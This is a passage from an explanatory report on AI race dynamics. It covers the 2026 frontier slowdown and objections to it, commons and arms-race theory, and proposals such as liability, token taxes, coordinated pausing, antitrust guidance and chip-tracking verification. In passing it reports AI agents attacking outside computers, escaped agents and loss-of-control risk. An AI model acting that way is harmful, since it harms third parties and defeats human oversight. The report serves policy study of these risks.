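The companies kept releasing stronger models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a Washington Post report that OpenAI had also kept releasing advanced models.

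These releases do not contradict Amodei's proposal, since he had said from the start that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. A company can also release a model it has already built while delaying the next one. But the releases earned money for further development and gave rivals new products to beat. Anthropic was delaying a model that did not yet exist, so customers saw no sign of the delay in the autumn's products.

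The slowdown was also uneven. One reaction to Amodei's November essay contrasted his call for government limits with Google's apparent readiness to press ahead, although Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had endorsed the first essay. If Google did not slow down, it gained up to six weeks on Anthropic. Clark and Favaro had given this loss in June as the reason not to act alone, but Anthropic accepted it, so competition had not made a unilateral delay of this length impossible.

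### The stock listing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these months, and Tech Trenches lists the coincidences in timing. The company filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June and published its warning about self-improving AI three days later. It disclosed the delay to investors in October, joined the Nasdaq on 19 November, and presented the delay as a safety measure eleven days later. A reputation for responsibility may help sell shares, and so may the suggestion that a company's product is almost too powerful to use. The share price rose 7 or 8 percent on the morning of the second essay.

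The rise is weak evidence about the essay, because investors had known about the delay for five weeks. The shares were also about to join a widely followed index that day, which forces some funds to buy them, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. The dates are weak evidence too. Between 22 September and 30 November, every day was within 17 days of one of Anthropic's model releases, its public filing or its listing, so almost anything the company published would have looked well timed.

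Amodei replies to doubts about his motives by pointing to his record. He has worked on the risks of AI since 2016, before Anthropic existed, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. According to Tech Trenches, he said that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. A company could have published these essays in the weeks around a listing whether it was sincere or cynical. The four-month delay is harder to explain as marketing, though Anthropic is again the main source for how much the delay reduced its lead.

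### Regulatory capture

A second suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that frontier developers can afford many lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he added that Amodei spoke at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

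The law Amodei describes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would affect a company trying to catch up but not a small firm that builds products on other companies' models. An evaluation team costing $20 million a year would take 20 percent of a developer's budget if it spends $100 million, but only 0.2 percent if it spends $10 billion. The waiting period, by contrast, would hold back whichever company has the newest frontier model while those behind it caught up, so a market leader that only wanted to stay ahead would be unlikely to request it.

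Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives the critics a better argument. Under the draft bill that became public in October, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic soon said it would revise the part that overrode state rules, such as those on incident reporting. By 30 November Amodei was arguing that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Avery Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. The change suggests that public criticism can shift a company's position, but according to Tech Trenches, the proposed speed limit still has no bill or sponsor.

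### The China objection

The most common argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down too. Trump said at the signing of the Accord that the race would have a winner and a loser and probably no second place. Amodei takes the worry seriously, so he combines pacing with tighter controls on chip exports and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

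A one-time delay of six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, while advancing more slowly than China would keep shrinking it. If American companies advanced at three quarters of the Chinese pace, a six-month lead would last two years. Mowshowitz thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions because its advantage is large enough and it has other ways to hold China back. He also doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further if they caught up.

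Slowing down at home while restricting China has drawbacks. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to restrain China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The New Indian Express argues that the plan fits the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader holds back and the weaker side races. In that model, the weaker side stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and a chip shortage does not change that view. Yet Amodei's first essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

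Export controls could still provide the time that Amodei's plan needs to work. But they make an agreement harder to reach if they persuade China that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. Information about incidents could make an agreement easier, since a Chinese official who reads how a group of AI agents attacked outside computers may worry about Chinese AI agents doing the same. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting such incidents, though the hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

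## How the cases compare with the tragedy of the commons and the arms race

Two older theories also describe rivals who make one another worse off. The tragedy of the commons explains how people ruin a resource they share, and arms-race theory explains why hostile states keep adding weapons. Each fits some of the eight AI cases well and others badly.

### Hardin's pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Every herdsman makes the same calculation, so the herd grows until the grass is gone. "Ruin is the destination toward which all men rush," Hardin writes. His subject is human overpopulation, and the pasture is a metaphor for it.

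A tragedy of the commons requires a shared stock, such as grass, where whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. It also requires open access, meaning nobody can keep users out or limit what they take. In Alexander's lake example, the stock is the water's capacity to absorb waste.

The weak point in Hardin's account is that it assumes open access, when most real commons have rules. Haller, Gerber and colleagues argue in *Ostrom’s legacy of robustness and the ‘Swiss commons lab’* that Hardin described open access and mislabelled it as a commons. In the Swiss Alps, local users' organisations have managed shared pastures and forests for centuries.

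### Ostrom's fishers

In *Reflections on the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) models Hardin's pasture as a prisoner's dilemma. Two herders who both limit their animals earn 10 each, and two who both graze as many as they can earn nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. She thinks such models are dangerous as a basis for policy because the models treat the rules as fixed. Herders, unlike the prisoners in the dilemma, can often change the rules.

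Her example is the fishing town of Alanya in Turkey. In the early 1970s, its roughly 100 fishers competed for the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a better system. Every September the fishers list all the usable spots, spaced far enough apart that one boat's nets do not block another's fish, and draw lots for them. Each boat then moves one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day until May, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots.

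The system is almost self-enforcing, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will certainly go there and find anyone who has taken it. The fishers have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse. They had some help from the state, which gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements through national law. The rules share out fishing spots but don't limit the total catch, so Alanya is better evidence that users can end a fight over access than that they can prevent overuse.

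Ostrom looked for specific rules that worked everywhere and gave up, because successful groups had such different ones. She found instead that long-lasting systems tended to share some general conditions:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and users who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most users have a say in changing the rules.
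- The users, or people who answer to them, monitor both the resource and one another.
- Penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, local groups work within larger ones.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies of these conditions, and about two thirds supported them. Real users relied on milder penalties than the two loan-screening firms in the repeated game, which stayed honest under the threat that a single violation would end cooperation for good. Ostrom's team found no group that punished violations this way.

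Communication also matters. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker, eight people could each invest tokens in a shared resource that paid less as total use increased. Game theory predicted that the group would invest 64 tokens, although it would have earned considerably more by investing 36. When people could not talk, they invested even more than 64. Talking reduced the overuse, even though their agreements were not binding.

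Frontier developers meet some of these conditions, since they are few and know who the others are. But a fisher in Alanya can spot cheating while out fishing, whereas a developer learns little about a rival's unreleased models by building its own. A group can also govern itself well while harming outsiders. Haller and colleagues criticise Ostrom for neglecting power, including the question of who belongs to the group. Six AI companies, for example, could agree on rules that suited all six and harmed everyone else.

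### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms-race model, as Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, presents it, has one equation for each country:

growth in A's arms = k × B's arms − a × A's arms + g

growth in B's arms = l × A's arms − b × B's arms + h

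Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains each country, and g and h are grievances that don't depend on the level of arms. The race stabilizes if a × b is greater than k × l, and keeps escalating if it is smaller.

Suppose two identical countries start with no arms and each has a grievance of 10. In the first year, each adds 10 units. In the second year, if k is 0.2 and a is 0.4, each adds 2 in response to its rival, subtracts 4 because of cost and adds 10 for its grievance, a net rise of 8. If k is 0.4 and a is 0.2, the net rise is 12.

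| Arms of each country after | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable race (k = 0.2, a = 0.4) | 34 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| Unstable race (k = 0.4, a = 0.2) | 74 | 260 | 1,867 | No limit |

Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, allows a negative grievance, which represents goodwill. With a grievance of −10 in the unstable race, the outcome depends on where the countries start. If each starts with 40 units of arms, they drop to 38 the next year and keep disarming, but if each starts with 60, they rise to 62 and keep arming. An agreement can therefore work if it comes before arms reach the tipping point of 50 units, while the same goodwill would fail later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face a similar problem if they start far above the safety threshold.

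More rivals can also destabilise a race. If k is 0.3 and a is 0.4, two countries with a grievance of 10 settle at 100 units each. With a third identical country, each reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction doubles to 0.6 and exceeds the cost term of 0.4. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair would be stable alone.

The evidence for Richardson's equations is limited. Military spending grew exponentially before the First World War, as they predict for an unstable race, but arms industries and domestic politics could have caused this growth without any reaction to rivals. According to Smith, most surveys find little evidence that countries follow stable equations of this kind. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 until 1997, about the time both went nuclear. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if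 they did not stop to think", and elsewhere called his treatment a caricature.

The same ambiguity affects AI. A company may speed up because its rivals do, or because its own technology lets it. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's own use of AI. In Richardson's model, a country's existing arms slow its further buildup, whereas an AI developer's existing capability would then speed up its growth. Such a developer could keep accelerating even if the competition ended.

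### The security dilemma

Richardson's equations do not explain why countries feel threatened. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) shows how states can end up arming against each other even if none of them wants to attack. This can happen because many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. But the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid foreign coasts and cut off other countries' trade.

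Jervis compares states satisfied with the status quo to the hunters in a stag hunt. All would prefer to disarm together, but none wants to disarm alone. He thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does. Opponents of a rush to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

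American companies now face the same question about China. They can slow down if their lead is large enough to let them respond later should China keep going, but not if losing the lead even briefly would be fatal. Steps that protect the lead, such as tighter chip controls, can look like an attack to China. Purely defensive AI is also hard to build, because a model that can find weaknesses in its owner's systems can find them in anyone else's.

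### The eight cases side by side

In the table, restraint is "dominated" where the actors are in a prisoner's dilemma and "risky" where they are in a stag hunt.

| Case | Actors | What they compete for | Who bears the harm | Restraint | Can anyone win? | Is the harm visible? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's essay | Farmers, firms, states | Profit, votes, survival | The competitors | Dominated on the lake, risky in the country with electric shocks | Only a ruler over everyone | Usually | Yes on the lake, no under a permanent ruler |
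| Critch's story | Companies, and countries that want to attract them | Speed and market share | Everyone, including owners | Dominated | No | Only late | Hardly |
| Gradual disempowerment | Companies and states | Profit and power | Most people, perhaps leaders too | Costly, but with unknown payoffs | Perhaps the machines' owners | Only late, especially in culture | Hardly, once people lose their leverage |
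| Layoff model | Firms in one industry | Lower costs | Workers and owners | Dominated | No | Layoffs are, their effect on sales less so | Partly |
| Race models | Companies or states | The first powerful AI, or profit | All rivals and outsiders | Either, depending on the danger | Usually, if there is no disaster | Not before the disaster | No |
| Experiments | People and AI models | Points, an audience, shared resources | Careless players, audiences or users | Depends on the risk in the race game | Yes in the race game | Yes in the race game, less so for false claims | Yes, because each run starts afresh |
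| Safety commitments | Frontier developers | Customers, staff and the lead | Mostly the public | Probably risky | Unclear | Weaker promises are, added danger is not | Promises yes, accidents perhaps not |
| The 2026 slowdown | Frontier developers, the United States and China | The lead in AI | Potentially everyone | Affordable for weeks, unknown for longer | Disputed | Barely, because progress is private | Delays yes, loss of control no |

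The tragedy of the commons fits Alexander's lake and the layoff model best. In the layoff model, the shared resource is customers' spending. Unlike a pasture, which grows back if herders cut their herds, this spending recovers only if laid-off workers find other income. The shared computing budget in *Worse Together* is also a commons, though the agents mostly wasted it through confusion rather than greed. Exchanging messages helped the agents, as it helped Ostrom's volunteers.

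Critch's story begins like an arms race and ends like a tragedy of the commons. Each firm gains more from automating as others automate, much as the countries in Richardson's model build up arms in response to one another, and no cost slows the firms down. The firms then use up the land, water and oxygen that people need. *Moloch's Bargain* also resembles an arms race, because two influencers who both train their models on audience reactions end up level again.

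The safety commitments and the 2026 slowdown are closer to a security dilemma. Anthropic, for example, weakened its promise to pause because of what it expected rivals to do.

Neither the tragedy of the commons nor the arms race fits most of the race models. Freedom from disaster is a public good that the rivals share, and one rival's safety does not use up another's, whereas a commons can be depleted. Herders also get some warning of overgrazing, and Alanya's fishers had a decade for trial and error, but a single disaster allows neither. Most of the modelled races also have a winner, whereas military arms races, as Smith points out, have no finish line. The modelled races are best understood as contests for a prize in which every contestant shares the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model comes closest to Richardson's arms race model, because it has no finish line and its firms keep adjusting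 to each other's speed.

Gradual disempowerment fits worst, because the people who lose most may not be competitors at all. Hardin's herdsmen ruin themselves by overgrazing their shared pasture, but a worker replaced by AI has not overused anything. Haller and colleagues' question about who belongs to the group is more useful. As the products of Swiss pastures and forests lost value, the commoners came to depend on state subsidies and lost bargaining power, though the state still pays to keep their work going. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people whose labour has lost its value would depend on governments with less reason to pay.

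### Whether competition lowers standards

Governments have long competed for business, and their record offers a test of the idea of a race to the bottom. Critics of globalisation have argued that countries must weaken their environmental and labour rules to attract companies that can move anywhere. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, review the evidence and report that most scholars found little support for this claim.

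For example, David Wheeler of the World Bank reasoned that such a race should make air dirtier both in poor countries that attract polluters and in rich ones that loosen their rules to compete. But air quality had improved significantly in major cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States. Complying with pollution rules costs most firms too little to justify moving, and poor communities often pressure polluters directly.

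Competition may still have an effect even where the air has become cleaner. Vogel and Kagan point out that governments may hold back from the stricter rules their citizens want because they fear, rightly or wrongly, that they will lose business. This "political drag" is hard to measure because nobody can observe the rules a country would have had without foreign competition. Porter suggested that industrialising countries hesitate to enforce their rules for fear of losing out to other poor countries, but offered no systematic evidence.

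Standards can also rise. Vogel calls this the California effect, after the state that has led the United States in regulating car emissions since the early 1970s. A carmaker that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's standards. Making one kind of car is cheaper than making two, so the company gains if its home country adopts the same standards, especially if domestic rivals are not ready for them. It may therefore join environmentalists in lobbying for stricter rules.

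The evidence for this effect is mixed. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* finds that developing countries' car exports to stricter markets go together with stricter emission standards at home. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of reducing pollution of all kinds in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played a minor role at best. Both results make sense if the effect works through standards for traded products, such as cars, rather than through limits on pollution from factories.

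Labour rules mostly concern how firms make things, so this route protects them less. A shirt looks the same whether or not its maker had a safe workplace. The labour record is less reassuring than the environmental one, as Olney's study of employment protection suggested, but it does not show a general collapse. Vogel and Kagan cite Geoffrey Garrett's finding that government spending in rich countries tended to rise as their economies became more open. A generous safety net may help a country adapt to changing markets.

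AI safeguards include both kinds of rule. A filter against weapons requests is part of the product, so a large market can demand it of every company that sells there. A developer that publishes a safety framework for California also has reason to want the same rule elsewhere. Anthropic supported the California law. But a 14-day wait before using a new model in internal research is like a factory rule. Customers cannot see it, and a company that skips it may improve its next model sooner.

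Vogel and Kagan also describe work by Spar and Yoffie, who expect races to the bottom mainly where products are similar, rules differ greatly between countries, and moving is cheap. Data centres are expensive to abandon, which should slow a race between governments, but trained models are easy to copy abroad, which could speed one up.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think that calling AI a race helps to make it one. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people keep using the word even where the incentives are not those of a race, because they readily imagine strangers as enemies in a contest that only one side can win. She responds to several objections to slowing down, including Alexander's warning that it would mainly hold back the United States and the more careful companies.

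Grace compares three simple games. In the first, building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. In the second, building anything destroys everything both sides own. In the third, building carries a 50 percent chance of destruction, and the survivors continue as in the first game. Her figures give these payoffs to each player:

| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build | Game |
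|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | Stag hunt |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 | No reason to build |

With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and a stag hunt if it is between 45 and 90 percent. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. But she stresses that the game's numbers are invented, and in them extinction is no worse than losing the race. If the loss from destruction were 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall to about 8 percent. The upper one would stay at 90 percent, because the danger cancels out as it does in Tan's race model.

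The charge against race talk is strongest in the stag hunt. At a 50 percent chance of destruction, a player should hold back only if the rival is more than 80 percent likely to hold back too. A speech that lowers the player's estimate of that likelihood from 85 to 75 percent would lead the player to race, and the rival, seeing this, would have reason to race too. The same speech would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player does better by racing whatever the rival does.

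Describing a situation as a race can also hide the option of stopping. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border before Russia did. The memo covers what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and it recommends building. Like Tan's model, it omits the possibility that neither would build.

Racing may not be the best response, even to a rival that is racing. In another of Grace's models, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a player who spends everything on it has no chance of building AI first. But half of that player's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. With Grace's settings, which include a 7 percent chance that unaligned AI causes doom, the player does best by spending everything on safety. This result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace does not think the models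 are very good. They are mainly useful for showing that a rival's decision to race does not automatically mean others must race too.

She adds that people have often held back valuable technologies because of ethics or safety. Many countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, though they never explicitly agreed not to. This is good evidence that profit does not make every technology inevitable, but weaker evidence about AI, because a country that cloned people would not threaten its neighbours within a few years, and countries did race to build nuclear weapons despite the danger.

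Governments and companies may have real reasons to fear falling behind, and describing the situation in different terms would not remove those reasons. But Grace observes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

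## Coordination mechanisms that could break the traps

If China proposed that both countries slow down, as Grace suggests it could, each side would still need a reason to keep the agreement. The two loan-screening firms from the first section show where that reason could come from. Each earns 10 if both keep human review and 6 if both drop it. A firm that drops review alone earns 12, while its rival earns 4.

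### Fines, repetition and contracts

A firm gains 2 by dropping review, whatever its rival does. A fine therefore deters this if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is more than 2. If inspectors catch a quarter of offenders, the fine must exceed 8, but if they catch four fifths, it need only exceed 2.5. Suppose the fine is 12 and the chance of detection is 25 percent. A firm then expects 9 if it alone drops review and 3 if both firms do. Keeping review becomes the dominant strategy, so each firm earns 10 and pays no fine.

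A heavier fine can make up for weak inspection only if the firm can pay it. A firm that owns 5 cannot lose more than 5, so inspectors would have to catch more than 40 percent of offenders.

As the first section showed, repeated play can keep both firms reviewing without a fine if each threatens to drop review for good once the other does. A firm that drops review first gains 2 in that round but loses 4 in every later round, so it ends up no better off if it values each round at least one third as much as the one before.

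The threat also depends on how soon the rival notices the cheating. If a firm can cheat for k rounds before its rival responds, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. The threat then deters a firm that can cheat for two rounds only if the firm values the next round at at least 58 percent of the current one. For five rounds, the minimum is 80 percent.

A conditional commitment, like the contract Nintil proposed for the fish farmers, binds a firm to keep review only if the other firm signs too. If A signs and B refuses, A is free to drop review and earns 6. If both sign, each earns 10, so each firm chooses between 10 and 6. A court must make the penalty for breaking the contract greater than 2, or a firm could gain by breaking it to earn 12. With more than two firms, some may refuse to sign, like the holdout on Alexander's lake.

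### Binding rules and liability

Governments can fine companies, or forbid them to operate without a safeguard. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. By November, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use too. This matters because companies can race with models they never release.

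Rules like these can come too early or too late. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they are hard to manage. He argues that detailed rules written in 2023 would probably have missed the main risks, but Congress can take several years to act, and AI now changes greatly in that time.

Rules also need inspectors who are willing to report bad news. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the independence of the evaluators Amodei favours. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties do not show that either evaluator has hidden anything. But if developers choose and pay their evaluators,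 the evaluators have a reason to be lenient, and competition for clients could become another race to the bottom. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers.

Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every safety rule. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion, and it has reason to count only a fiftieth of the expected damage.

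Liability works best when a victim can trace an injury to a specific product, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Slow harm is harder to bring to court. If ten firms each erode public trust a little, no customer can show which of them caused the loss.

### Taxes on AI use

The automation tax from the layoff model would require a government to estimate how many tasks each firm had automated. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing sales of AI output instead. Developers already bill by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. With a 10 percent tax, a developer would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed.

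Cloud companies, which run the models and already keep usage records, would check the developers' figures. If they could not verify a count, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, as Norway does with oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generated its output. Irwin, Wu and Barez rate the tax as highly auditable, but they say the first two checks are unsolved problems. For now, auditors would need the inside access that developers are most reluctant to give.

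The tax would apply where the customer is, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its data centres, and countries without AI companies would get some revenue. But a firm could escape it by running a freely available model on its own computers. Powerful countries might also retaliate, as the United States threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that a group of countries, such as the EU, could resist such pressure better than one country alone.

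The proposal would do little about the layoff trap, because it exempts AI that one business sells to another. In the ten-firm example, a firm would still gain 25 by replacing a worker. If the tax did cover business use, a 10 percent rate would add 7 to the AI's cost of 70 and reduce the gain to 18. The rate would have to exceed about 36 percent before firms kept their workers, and the tax would also raise the price of AI that replaces nobody. A token tax is therefore better suited to replacing lost wage-tax revenue than to slowing automation.

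Amodei proposes rewarding employers who avoid layoffs. In the ten-firm example, paying a firm 45 for each worker it kept would affect its choice exactly as much as the automation tax of 45 per task. But taxpayers would fund the payments, including those for workers the firm would have kept anyway.

### Pausing together

Frontier developers are few enough to make agreements among themselves. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that they test their models for dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer would stop training and releasing it and alert the others, and all of them would stop work on similar models. They would also restrict access to similar models already in use, which is impossible if people have downloaded copies. They would then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume work only when they meet agreed safety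 thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, each with its own weakness:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Falling behind may cost more than bad publicity |
| Collective agreement | A promise to one another, possibly a contract | It may violate antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with the auditor | A developer can refuse to renew the contract |
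| Legal requirement | Penalties | It binds only developers within the law's reach |

Public pressure can come from recruits as well as customers. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account. A company that adopts safety practices to attract staff may still find a long pause too expensive.

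A pause that binds everyone also makes developers more willing to look for danger. Suppose a thorough test has a 20 percent chance of triggering a pause, and a developer that pauses alone would lose 10 units of ground to its rivals. Running the test then carries an expected loss of 2 units, which makes a weaker test more attractive. If its rivals had to pause too, the developer would lose time but not its position. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it risked losing ground because no agreement required other developers to stop.

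The hardest part is deciding when a model has failed. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". People who agree with that statement could still disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous enough. Alaga and Schuett leave open where to set the danger threshold and which models count as similar.

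### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI as a restriction on output and condemn it automatically, however good the safety reasons. Existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection.

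In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a race-to-the-bottom argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Court ruled that the society could not justify suppressing competition by claiming that competition was itself harmful.

In late 2026 lawyers disagreed about how far this reasoning applied to AI. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that the law already protects such agreements. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had created a problem for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures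 and treated any delay as a side effect.

Few other experts and officials who commented wanted a formal antitrust exemption. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, says that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competitors. But at least one expert thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or official guidance.

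The critics have a good point, because firms can gain from bad agreements as well as good ones. The loan-screening firms would earn more by jointly keeping human review, but they might also earn more by jointly raising prices. An exemption for any pact that its members called safe could allow both.

Antitrust law can protect safety. Clubic describes how European carmakers worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies that agreed not to exceed a low safety standard could face a similar charge.

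Many of the experts favoured official guidance. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in 2026. Mondaq suggests as a model a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats as long as they kept prices and business plans to themselves. Similar guidance could help AI companies share information about escaped agents, but would not settle whether they could agree on a speed limit.

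Companies don't need an antitrust exemption to slow down alone, let evaluators in or obey a law that slows all of them. They would need one mainly for a private pact on speed, the kind of agreement most open to abuse. Without an exemption, even discussing such a pact is legally risky. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes the September suit, in which four subscribers claim that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI should slow down for safety but object to companies arranging it privately.

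### Inspecting chips and data centres

No court can fine the United States or China for racing to develop AI. If the two agreed to hold back, the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side stopped holding back too. Such an agreement therefore resembles a repeated game, and detecting cheating early is essential.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the computation used to train a model and restrict some research, but people could keep using existing AI. Members would verify one another's compliance mainly by tracking AI chips.

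*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

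Several methods could help inspectors monitor chips they already know about:

- **Location.** *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes timing a chip's replies to a trusted computer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away.
- **Power use.** In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a power meter outside the chips picks up the regular rhythm of training, even if the operator claims to be only running finished models. Over a long training run, it catches most cheats within a day. Varying the amount of work in each step makes the cheating harder to detect.
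- **Data traffic.** Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

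Most of this technology is not ready for use against a determined state. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips, for example, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide use. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes more optimistically that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

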